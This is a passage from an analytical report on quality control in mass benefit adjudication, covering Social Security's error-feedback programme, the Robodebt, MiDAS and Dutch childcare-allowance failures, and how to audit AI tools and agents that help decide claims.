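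The scientists supplied evidence for one application, much as a specialist might write a letter about the warehouse worker's back. The 1982 experiments with judges showed that such evidence can change a decision, but it would not necessarily help the examiner with the next file. The cost is also discouraging for an agency that decides more than two million initial claims a year.

Both trials are consistent with the finding that random reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals left appeals and remands unchanged. The Board's reviewers wrote to a judge only when they found an error, and only about that draft. King County's inspectors compared judgments every week, whether or not anyone had made a mistake, and Ho looked for the effect in their later work.

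### Social Security's feedback programme

By the early 2000s SSA had learned that the reasons for remanding judges' decisions hardly changed over time, and that remands had done little to change judges' behaviour. A remand gives one judge feedback on one case, often long after the hearing. Between 2009 and 2011, SSA began to analyse the errors in bulk.

SSA's Appeals Council mapped the issues that arise in about 2,000 types of decision and listed 156 specific errors. Each error has a numeric code and belongs to one of ten groups that follow the five-step test. If a judge ignored the opinion of the warehouse worker's doctor, the Council's staff could record the error under the same code they used in similar cases. SSA then made heat maps, grids that show which errors are common in particular hearing offices or among particular judges. Ho and colleagues report that the maps also revealed unclear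 policies, which SSA rewrote.

Judges received the results in several ways. SSA introduced training in how to apply its policies at each step. New judges took it during orientation from the summer of 2010, and most serving judges took it at summer meetings between 2011 and 2013. In 2011 judges got a dashboard called "How MI Doing?", which compares a judge's record with other judges' records and, after a remand, suggests training on the issue concerned. SSA also gave some judges the results of their focused reviews, which covered an average of 99 cases each.

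A judge who thinks a remand was mistaken can use the Appeals Council Feedback Initiative to ask the Council member who ordered it to reconsider. If they still disagree, a panel of two managing judges and two managing Council members discusses the case. Successful objections count in the judge's quality statistics. The process gives SSA some information about whether the Council is right, which it lacked in the Bellmon years.

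### Why did allowance rates fall?

Judges' allowance rates peaked at 69 percent in 2008, and by 2015 they were 22 points below their 2007 level. Gerald Ray, a former senior official at the Appeals Council, described the data programme in "A Government Success Story", a 2015 article written with the law professor Jeffrey Lubbers. The programme's contribution to the fall is less certain.

In *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*, Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023) analysed 4.1 million decisions on Disability Insurance appeals. They added possible causes to a statistical model one group at a time and recorded how much of the fall each group explained. SSA funded the study and employs Strand.

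| Group of causes | Points of the 22-point fall |
|---|---|
| Hearing office, unemployment, type of claim and assignment | 0.8 |
| Newer judges replacing older ones | 3.6 |
| New training and focused reviews | 1.8 |
| Office conditions, such as how many judges allowed claims without a hearing | 1.8 |
| Unexplained | 14.0 |

The earlier estimate that policy changes explain 28 to 36 percent of the fall combines the three middle rows. Direct feedback, through training and focused reviews, accounts for less than a tenth of the fall. Serving judges' allowance rates dropped by about two percentage points after the training. This is one of the study's better estimates because SSA trained judges at different times, so the researchers could compare judges who had taken the course with those who had not yet taken it.

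Judges' allowance rates fell by 4.5 percentage points after a focused review, but SSA had not picked these judges at random. By 2015 it had reviewed only 3 percent of judges, so the reviews lowered the national rate by little more than a tenth of a point. Some managers believed that reviews also influenced colleagues in the same office, but Hoynes and colleagues looked for this effect and found none.

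New judges had a larger influence. SSA hired few judges between 1999 and 2007, before the new list of candidates opened. The allowance rate of judges hired in 2008 was 3.4 percentage points lower than that of judges already serving, and the rate of those hired in 2015 was 13.9 points lower. Judges hired from 2011 onwards received the new training when they started, so these figures may include some of its effect. But the 2015 recruits' rate was 6.6 points lower than that of the 2011 recruits, who had the same training. Differences in whom SSA hired, or in attitudes at the agency when they joined, must explain the rest.

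The unexplained 14 points include the effects of anything that changed for all judges at once, such as the caps on output and the Daugherty scandal of 2011. They also include any effect of the dashboard, because every office received it at the same time and the researchers had no comparison group.

The timing of the decline gives a little evidence about its causes. The typical judge's allowance rate fell from 65 percent in 2007 to 54 percent in 2011 and 45 percent in 2015. More than half of the drop had happened by 2011, when SSA had trained only 41 percent of judges. The scandal broke too late to explain much of that first drop, and the caps came later still.

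Changes in the claims seem a weaker explanation. Accounting for claimants' ages, types of impairment and other recorded characteristics barely changed the estimates, and state agencies kept allowing 35 to 38 percent of initial claims. But the records do not show how severe each impairment was, and Hoynes and colleagues do not list the wait for a hearing among their controls. The hearing queue shrank from 15.6 months' work in 2007 to 10.7 in 2012. Shorter waits leave claimants less time to get worse or collect new records, so they could have lowered the allowance rate without any judge changing standards.

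### Fewer errors or fewer grants?

Even if feedback had caused the whole fall, claimants and taxpayers would want to know whether judges were making fewer mistakes. Suppose 50 of every 100 people who reach a hearing are entitled to benefits. At first, judges allow 69 of the 100, including 27 who are not entitled, and wrongly deny eight. The table shows three ways the number allowed could fall to 47.

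| | Wrong allowances | Wrong denials | Error rate among allowances | Error rate among denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27 | 8 | 39% | 26% |
| Judges sort claims better | 5 | 8 | 11% | 15% |
| Judges are only stricter | 13 | 16 | 28% | 30% |
| Judges cut allowances indiscriminately | 18 | 21 | 38% | 40% |

Total errors could fall from 35 to 13 or rise to 39, and the allowance rate would be the same in each case. An agency that checked only allowances would see an improvement in all three cases. It also has to check denials to tell whether it is sorting cases better or just being stricter, because only better sorting lowers both error rates.

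Hoynes and colleagues' data on individual judges look more like growing strictness than the correction of mistakes. In 2007 a judge at the 90th percentile of generosity allowed 84 percent of claims, and one at the 10th allowed 43 percent. By 2015 the figures were 63 and 28 percent. The gap had narrowed from 41 points to 35, so judges had become somewhat more alike. But if feedback had been correcting mistakes in both directions, the allowance rate at the strict end should have risen, and it fell by 15 points. The strict judges of 2007 might also have been too generous, but nobody has shown that.

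Later earnings give some support to the denials. Among claimants whose result depended on the reforms, a denial raised the chance of earning above the limit for substantial work four years later by 14 percentage points. So at least 14 in every 100 of these people probably could work in the sense the law requires. Hoynes and colleagues estimate that more than half of those denied had no job, though that does not prove they were unable to work. They leave open whether the reforms improved the choice of whom to pay.

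SSA could still find out whether its decisions improved between 2008 and 2015 by having reviewers re-decide random samples of allowances and denials from both years, under the same rules and without knowing the year or the original result. A narrower test would compare judges trained in 2011 with judges trained in 2013 by counting the errors that the course covered in random samples of their decisions from the months in between. The warehouse worker's judge may have learned to explain why a doctor's opinion carries little weight. That would prevent a remand, but it would help the worker only if the judge also weighed the opinion properly.

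### The 1973 and 2021 recommendations

In 1973 the Administrative Conference recommended that benefit agencies manage their caseloads actively and collect statistics on the quality of decisions. On 16 December 2021 it adopted a longer recommendation, in 23 paragraphs, for agencies that decide cases of any kind. The 2021 recommendation drew on the report by Ho and colleagues. That report's favourable account of Social Security comes partly from Ray, one of its three authors, who helped to run the programme.

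The Conference recommends that reviewers have expertise, enough time, and protection from pressure by the people whose work they check. GAO found in 2017 that output pressure made it hard for SSA's quality staff to complete reviews, which supports the advice about time. But the 2021 recommendation does not mention pressure from managers, which is the more serious danger. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the trouble came from the Board's own interest in a high accuracy rate.

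The Conference also suggests that agencies consider peer review, for which King County provides the best evidence. Ho and colleagues warn that peers can settle on the same wrong reading and approve one another's mistakes, so an agency that uses peer review still needs an outside check. They also want reviewers to examine the work of the staff who draft decisions, since a judge may dismiss criticism of a drafter's mistakes.

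Mashaw argued for sampling in 1973 partly because an agency that reviews every decision can correct errors one at a time, and so has less reason to deal with their cause. He also distrusted appeals as a guide to quality, calling them "mysteriously selective". The Administrative Conference agreed in 2021 that appealed cases may be unrepresentative, and sensibly recommended combining random samples with targeted ones. But it did not advise agencies to check denials as well as allowances. An agency could therefore follow all 23 paragraphs of the recommendation and still miss wrongful denials, which would make strict adjudicators look more accurate than they are.

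Reviewers can judge a decision by whether it would survive an appeal or by whether its reasoning follows the rules. The Conference recommends considering both. The first standard has the advantage that adjudicators respect the courts as an outside authority. But a decision can survive an appeal and still be wrong, and courts differ from region to region.

Whichever standard an agency picks, reviewers may apply it more leniently over time, as they did at the Board. Ho and colleagues propose having reviewers check one another's work and comparing the decisions they pass with later appeal results. The Conference's recommendation omits the first check. When trained inspectors in King County assessed the same kitchen, they disagreed most of the time, and there is little reason to expect quality reviewers to agree much better without practice.

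Agencies can review a decision before or after it issues. Reviewing a draft lets the agency correct an error before it harms anyone, while the adjudicator still remembers the case. Ho and colleagues cite research on managing staff that favours early feedback. The veterans' experiment, which also tested reviews of drafts, shows that early review alone is not enough. For judges, the Conference warns that review before a decision must not interfere with their independence. SSA's focused reviews avoid this problem because they use closed cases.

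The Conference advises agencies to tell adjudicators and their staff about good decisions as well as errors, within a reasonable time, and to pass recurring problems to trainers and rule-writers. Some agencies don't do all of this. Ho and colleagues describe one that sends error memoranda to the judge but not to the staff attorneys. Telling rule-writers about recurring problems may matter most for cases like the warehouse worker's. If examiners keep disagreeing about how much pain rules out light work, a clearer rule could help all of them, while individual feedback would only tell each one that a reviewer disagreed.

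Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not compared ways of giving feedback or choosing cases to review rigorously enough to say which work best. The Conference advises agencies to assess periodically whether their quality assurance systems achieve their goals. It suggests asking adjudicators and the public for their views, but these are weak evidence of accuracy. An agency would learn much more by randomly assigning adjudicators to a new form of review, as King County did.

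### What agencies have adopted

Several agencies were already doing parts of what the Conference recommended. Judges in several regions of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides federal employment disputes, read one another's drafts. At the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which hears discrimination complaints, supervisors check every appeal decision that staff attorneys write. Supervisors at the immigration service's appeals office meet regularly and can raise recurring problems. However, the office had cut back their checks on some officers' drafts as caseloads grew.

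The Conference can only advise, and it did not ask agencies to report what they had done, so it is hard to count how many have followed the 2021 recommendation. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has since moved closer to the Conference's advice with its new accuracy procedure and monthly remand reports, although GAO's 2023 criticism is a more likely cause than the recommendation. SSA has moved away from that advice by dropping its accuracy target for state agencies.

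## Why checks failed in three automated benefit systems

Peer review and feedback can correct adjudicators who misapply a rule. But if the rule is wrong, adjudicators who follow it more closely make more mistakes, and software follows rules more closely than any examiner. Benefit agencies demanded money back from tens of thousands of people in Michigan and the Netherlands, and hundreds of thousands in Australia, who did not owe it or owed far less. All three agencies had appeals, auditors or outside watchdogs.

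### Robodebt

Australian working-age benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the earnings that recipients had reported with their annual pay in tax records, going back to 2010–11. The public came to call the scheme Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method:

1. Take the person's pay for the whole year from the tax office.
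2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare that average with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Ask the person to explain any difference.
5. If the person does not disprove it, demand repayment of the benefit.

From July 2016 an online system did most of this work.

Suppose the warehouse worker had lived in Australia, where the tax year starts in July. She earned A$2,000 a fortnight until December, A$26,000 in all, then hurt her back and lived on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight until June. She correctly reported no earnings while on the benefit. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

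| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not checked | A$50 |

The software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850, when she owed nothing. The annual income figure was correct to the dollar, so checking it against the tax record again would not have revealed the mistake.

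Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data as an expert for the later inquiry, found that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable ones, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many, like the warehouse worker, were on benefit for only part of the year. For them, averaging moves pay from months when they had a job into months when they did not, so the error nearly always creates a debt.

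The department had evidence of this before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand, though some of the differences may have been small. The same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The March 2015 proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed".

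A pilot in 2015 covered 2,600 people. About 60 percent never responded, far more than the department had assumed. This should have worried officials, because people who did not reply could end up with a debt under the scheme. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017, without effect.

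By then the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism. Ministers and officials defended it by saying that nothing had changed, since the department had always used averaging, and that averaging was a last resort, used only when people failed to supply better information. They also pointed out that about 80 percent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, rejected the first defence. Staff had previously used averaging seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that earnings were steady. The "last resort" defence fails for a similar reason, because 60 percent of people in the pilot had not responded, which made averaging the normal method. Critics called the 20 percent left over from the 80 percent figure an error rate, which the department denied. The real error rate was probably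 much higher than either side supposed, because the 80 percent included debts that rested only on an average nobody had disproved.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with law and policy. The Royal Commission found that the two departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office. Officials gave the office the 2014 legal advice, falsely explained that the scheme had since been adjusted, and withheld the instructions on which the advice was based. The department also hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which prepared a critical report that the government never formally received.

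The Administrative Appeals Tribunal also gave warnings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that, from 2016 onwards, the tribunal was not satisfied in 431 cases that debts based on averaging were accurate, and accepted averaging in the circumstances of 114 others. These numbers do not give an error rate for all debts, because people choose whether to appeal. But the tribunal's reason, that an average does not prove what someone earned in a fortnight, applied equally to people who never appealed, and the department treated each ruling as settling only that case.

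Deanna Amato, who had worked for part of a year and studied for the rest, finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful when she challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November, and the court, with the consent of both parties, declared Amato's debt unlawful.

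The scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The government cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion in debts. It had collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission heard from families who linked suicides to the debts. A settlement in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, which brought the total to about A$2.4 billion. Ministers had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion.

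In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

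### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made nearly the same mistake over a shorter period, and then called the result fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided who qualified for unemployment benefit and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

Employers report wages by the quarter, while claimants report by the week. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefit for the other eight. The software averages her $6,500 over all 13 weeks, so it records her as earning $500 in each week for which she reported nothing. In Australia she would have received a demand for repayment. Michigan could also accuse her of lying, and state law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

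MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency reviewed some of the cases that the computer had decided by itself and found that 93 percent of the fraud findings were wrong. That figure covers only the reviewed cases, but people often cite it as the system's overall error rate, as the agency's director did in a letter to the state's auditors (Dale, 2023).

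A second review covered 28,000 fraud cases, apparently including some in which staff had taken part. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging quarterly wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, nearly 5,000 cases. The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice.

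The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. Employers often did not, so some people may have escaped a justified penalty. But the agency had accused them of fraud without that breakdown, the one document that could prove it, and could have asked for it first.

Claimants could appeal, but an appeal is of little use to someone who does not understand the accusation. The state's Auditor General reported in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Another state audit, in January 2017, criticised the agency for not pursuing delinquent employers aggressively enough, and was at least the fifth critical audit since 2011 (Associated Press, 2017). Both concerns were reasonable, but clearer letters and more collection from employers would not have made the fraud findings correct.

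Journalists at FOX 17 publicised individual cases, and lawyers for claimants sued. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015 and said staff would check its findings. This protected future claimants but not people the agency had already accused. US Representative Sander Levin called for a full review after the 93 percent figure came out. The agency completed its reviews in August 2017 and began refunding more than $20.8 million.

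The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. Dale described a $78 million contract to replace the software.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Software played a smaller part in the Netherlands. The tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their entitlement later. A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator. The tax office also admitted giving about 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had a second nationality.

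The main fault was in how the tax office then treated parents. From 2012 it treated them as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own contribution, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). It also gave them no reasons. If a parent received €12,000 towards childcare that cost €13,500 but could prove payments of only €13,300, a proportionate repayment would be about €200, but the tax office could demand the full €12,000.

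Officials argued that the law left them no choice but to demand full repayment, and for years the courts agreed. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this until October 2019. A quality reviewer who checked decisions against the case law would therefore have passed them. The parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented injustice*, criticised the legislature and the courts as well as the tax office, according to the Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English*. The officials' defence was partly true, but it could not justify refusing to give reasons or singling out people with two nationalities.

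Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, did much to expose the affair with the help of internal documents, and journalists and members of parliament pursued it. The government resigned in January 2021. Some parents had lost jobs, marriages and homes, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021), and the authorities had removed hundreds of children from their families. A second inquiry, in 2024, put much of the blame on stricter fraud laws that led agencies to punish innocent mistakes.

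The government promised each victim at least €30,000. About 69,000 people applied and the authorities recognised more than 43,000 as victims, who received just over €40,000 on average, according to the government announcement *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). That comes to at least €1.7 billion. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had also applied for compensation for further losses, such as a house or a job, and 3,300 had received it. The largest body handling these claims was settling about 300 a month in September, but it needed to settle 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027.

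Compensation was also mass adjudication, and it may have repeated the original fault in the opposite direction. For years the authorities assumed that the tax office had stopped people's allowances without first asking them for evidence. Government auditors did not examine the tax office's records of its letters until 2025, when they found them accurate and complete. A court then concluded that one family that had received more than €690,000 had not been treated with bias. The tax office had asked the mother for evidence several times, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*.

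The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The number comes from seven people involved in the assessments, so it is less reliable than an audit would be. If it is right, nearly half of the recognised parents did not qualify, and the mistake cost at least €600 million. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

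Some real victims may have received too little. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of one victim. The ruling does not automatically extend to other children. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about it in parliament, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the tax office had pursued the mother over eight benefit years for more than €200,000, only part of which she owed, and the court regarded the family as exceptional.

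### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad rule, applied consistently | Annual pay divided by 26 | Quarterly wages divided by 13 | Full repayment for small faults |
| Burden of proof moved to the claimant | People had to disprove the average | People had to answer an accusation they might not understand | Parents had to document every payment |
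| Human review removed or nominal | The average could stand without confirmation by employer or recipient | The computer made fraud findings until August 2015 | Officials made decisions but applied the same rule |
| Success measured by money | Savings promised in the budget | Auditors pressed for more collection, though from employers | Political pressure to recover money from fraudsters |
| Adverse rulings ignored | 431 tribunal cases | Less clear | Courts backed the rule until 2019 |

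Shifting the burden of proof to recipients did the most to hide the errors. Before Robodebt, compliance staff who found a mismatch could ask the employer what it had paid and when. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find payslips that might be five years old. Someone who had lost them, moved house or felt too ashamed to reply looked the same in the department's records as someone who owed the money.

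Those unanswered letters then counted as successes, because the measure was money recovered. SSA's savings estimates have a milder form of this fault, because they include benefits lost by claimants who gave up after a review. In Australia, a false debt that nobody contested counted in full towards the budget target, so an official who questioned it put the savings at risk. The Royal Commission gave two possible reasons why the brief on the pilot never reached the head of the department. Officials may have feared delivering bad news, or she may have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing.

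Restoring human review is the usual remedy, and it was necessary in Michigan, but the Dutch case is a reason not to rely on it. Dutch officials examined files themselves and still made ruinous demands because they were applying a rule that the courts supported. In Australia, the department required staff to complete a manual step before averaging from 2017, but the debts remained unlawful because staff still used the average.

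### What a check of consistency would have found

All three systems would have looked excellent by the standard of consistency that many agencies apply to their adjudicators. A reviewer who recalculated the warehouse worker's debt from the same tax record would also have arrived at A$5,850. Ten reviewers recalculating a mixed set of cases this way would have agreed on every one, giving a kappa of 1. Michigan's software would have produced the same fraud finding every time it processed the same case, and two Dutch officials applying the full-repayment rule would usually have demanded the same sum. A comparison of offices or officers would have found few outliers.

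The federal review of SSA's state agencies would have had the same difficulty, because its reviewers ask whether a decision follows policy and has support in the file. A decision based on averaging could have passed both tests, since averaging was the policy and the file contained a tax record.

Finding the error required facts that the system did not use. An auditor could have drawn 50 Robodebt debts at random, including those of people who never replied, obtained payroll records from the employers and recalculated each debt fortnight by fortnight. If the 2014 analysis was a fair guide, 47 or 48 of the 50 amounts would have been wrong. Even if only one debt in ten had been wrong, the chance of finding at least one would have been over 99 percent. The auditor would also have seen the cause, because one recipient who worked until December and claimed from January is enough to show that the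 rule fails for everyone with that pattern of work.

A sample of 50 of Michigan's computer-made fraud findings would probably have included about 47 wrong ones. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the error rate would then run from 84 to 98 percent. The system made roughly 2,500 findings a month, so a sample from its first month would have come before some 50,000 further accusations.

A Dutch sample would have shown that many parents had really used and paid for childcare, and that the missing sums were often small. It could not have settled whether the law required full repayment, which was for judges and parliament to decide, but it would have shown them how the rule affected families. A similar sample of recognised victims, checked against the tax office's letters, would have tested the assumption behind the compensation scheme. If NRC's sources are right, about 23 of 50 would have failed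 that check.

Fifty investigations of ten hours each would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one employee's year, so staff time was not the obstacle. Australia had already compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually, but the result stayed inside a department that wanted the scheme to go ahead. A sample protects claimants only if its results reach someone who can stop the system and has no stake in the savings.

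The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, freedom from bias and ease of use. Robodebt might have passed the technical part of such an audit, because the software divided by 26 correctly. The recommendation would be stronger if it also required the auditor to investigate a random sample of decisions using outside evidence and check whether the rule was lawful. Other recommendations deal with part of the legal question. They say that proposals to cabinet should state whether they need a change in the law, and that departments should track significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommended changes to the budget process and to how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

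## Auditing AI agents that decide at high volume

Robodebt's software did little more than divide annual income by 26. Benefit agencies now use AI to read medical records and check draft decisions for faults, and some companies let AI agents settle cases. An AI agent is a program built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. It can read a case, apply written instructions and act on the result, for example by refusing a claim or paying a refund.

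### AI in benefit agencies

The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) describes IMAGEN, an SSA tool that searches a claimant's medical records and organises the key evidence. Some state examiners use it for initial claims and reconsiderations. One claimant's records can exceed 1,000 pages, and by one estimate half of the material repeats earlier visits. The tool could save hours for the warehouse worker's examiner, but if it misses the one remark about how long she can stand, the examiner may never see it. SSA is improving IMAGEN with money from a federal fund for updating government software, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

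The Academy's task force included claimants' representatives, a federal employees' union and Microsoft staff. It wanted people to keep making disability decisions and called for independent evaluation and continuous monitoring of AI tools. The Social Security Administration now calls AI "super intelligence". Its *Super intelligence at Social Security* links to a strategy, a compliance plan and a public list of uses, but gives no accuracy figures itself.

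A senior VA technology official told a House subcommittee that trained employees decide every disability claim and that AI only supports them, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The subcommittee's senior Democrat replied that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which makes that supervision harder. VA's inspector general had also found that about 8,000 automated pension decisions or letters left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A fault in automated text can therefore affect thousands of people before anyone stops it, although this count does not give an error rate.

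### Insight, Social Security's checker of draft decisions

SSA's best-documented AI tool, Insight, looks for mistakes in judges' decisions. Hearing office staff run it on drafts, and Appeals Council staff run it on decisions that judges have already issued. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, explain how it works:

1. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text of the decision.
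2. It retrieves facts about the claimant from SSA's records, such as her date of birth.
3. Fixed rules and statistical models look for about 30 kinds of problem.
4. Staff see a warning about each possible problem and decide what to do about it.

If a draft decision in the warehouse worker's case applied a rule for people under 50, Insight could detect the mistake from her date of birth. It can also find contradictions between paragraphs of a decision. It cannot determine whether she can stand for most of the day, and it doesn't decide any part of a claim.

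The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019) reports a study of about 50,000 Appeals Council cases in which analysts could choose whether to use Insight. Those who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, against 0.7 for the others, and supervisors returned 12.6 percent of their cases for quality problems, against 21.5 percent. The difference is encouraging, but careful analysts may have been more willing to try a new tool. SSA could have settled the question by giving Insight to a randomly chosen half of the analysts.

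A second study tested two of the warnings and found a precision of more than 86 percent. Precision is the share of warnings that point to a real problem, so it does not measure how many problems the software misses. If a set of decisions contained 200 errors and Insight gave 100 warnings, 86 of them correct, it would have found 43 percent of the errors. One user told the auditors he had found legal errors in a decision Insight had passed.

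SSA expected Insight to reduce remands from the Appeals Council, but it first required hearing offices to use the tool only for decisions that fully granted the claim. Claimants have no reason to appeal those decisions, so few could come back as remands. The auditors could not determine whether Insight had improved drafts or reduced remands, because SSA had not compared decisions written with and without it. Of the 274 users who answered the auditors' survey, about three-quarters found the warnings useful, but one in five thought them inaccurate. SSA had spent $3.4 million on the software, but its policy office had not yet checked whether the warnings reflected the agency's rules.

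SSA agreed to develop better measures. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands as "limited". They were sympathetic to Insight, since one of them, Gerald Ray, had been a senior official in the office that built it.

### What companies report

Some companies let software handle the whole case. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, announced in early 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, including refunds and returns. As evidence of quality, the company reported that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent. Repeat enquiries can fall because customers give up as well as because their problems are solved, so the drop is as ambiguous as the unanswered letters under Robodebt.

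A class action filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, relied on a prediction program to cut short elderly patients' nursing care. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and more than 90 percent of those appeals succeeded. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Even if the allegations are true, the overturn rate is weak evidence of how many uncontested refusals were wrong.

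The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish reports on how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The Act does not define an error, so the reported rate depends on what the platform chooses to count as one.

### Legal duties

For American federal agencies, the main rules are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone, such as whether she gets a benefit. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and let those affected appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. An agency may also argue that a tool that only summarises evidence falls outside the definition, even if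 its examiners rarely look beyond the summary.

European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and generally entitles the person to contest the decision and have a human review it. The EU's AI Act classes software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so it will have to meet requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight once that part of the act takes effect. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified clinician, not software alone, to make an insurer's decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

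These rules require organisations to monitor their systems but do not specify how many decisions to check or against what standard. An agency could therefore formally comply while checking far too few decisions to find errors.

### What carries over from auditing people

Having human adjudicators decide the same case again is expensive, and a judge who sees a file twice may remember it. An auditor can run an AI agent on the same file ten times, starting afresh each time, for little more than the cost of computing. Suppose the auditor does this with 1,000 files. The agent gives the same answer every time for 900 of them, and for each of the other 100 it allows the claim in six runs and denies it in four. Two further runs would then be expected to disagree on about 48 of those 100 files, or 4.8 percent of all 1,000. This measures the noise in the agent's decisions without human reviewers or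 ground truth, and the agency could send the 100 unstable cases to an examiner.

A technician can often make an agent more repeatable by setting it to produce its most likely answer every time. This hides the instability but makes the warehouse worker's case no clearer. The auditor should also change details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents or the claimant's name, and see whether the result changes. If a different name turns an allowance into a denial, the auditor has direct evidence of discrimination. Auditors of human judges rarely get such evidence, because no two real claimants differ only in their names.

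Unusual cases are also worth testing because, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance, many disabled people differ from the typical patterns that AI systems learn, and some data sets include few of them or fail to identify them. An agent could perform well on back pain claims and badly on claims involving a rare disease, and its overall error rate would hardly change.

An agent can give the same wrong answer every time. Copies of one model have the same training and usually the same instructions, so ten runs that all deny the warehouse worker are little more evidence than one. High agreement between copies is therefore even weaker evidence of accuracy than high agreement between two examiners who share a supervisor. When one judge misreads the rule on pain, colleagues' different results may reveal the error. If a single agent replaces all the judges and misreads the rule, the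 error affects every claimant and creates no disparity for an auditor to notice.

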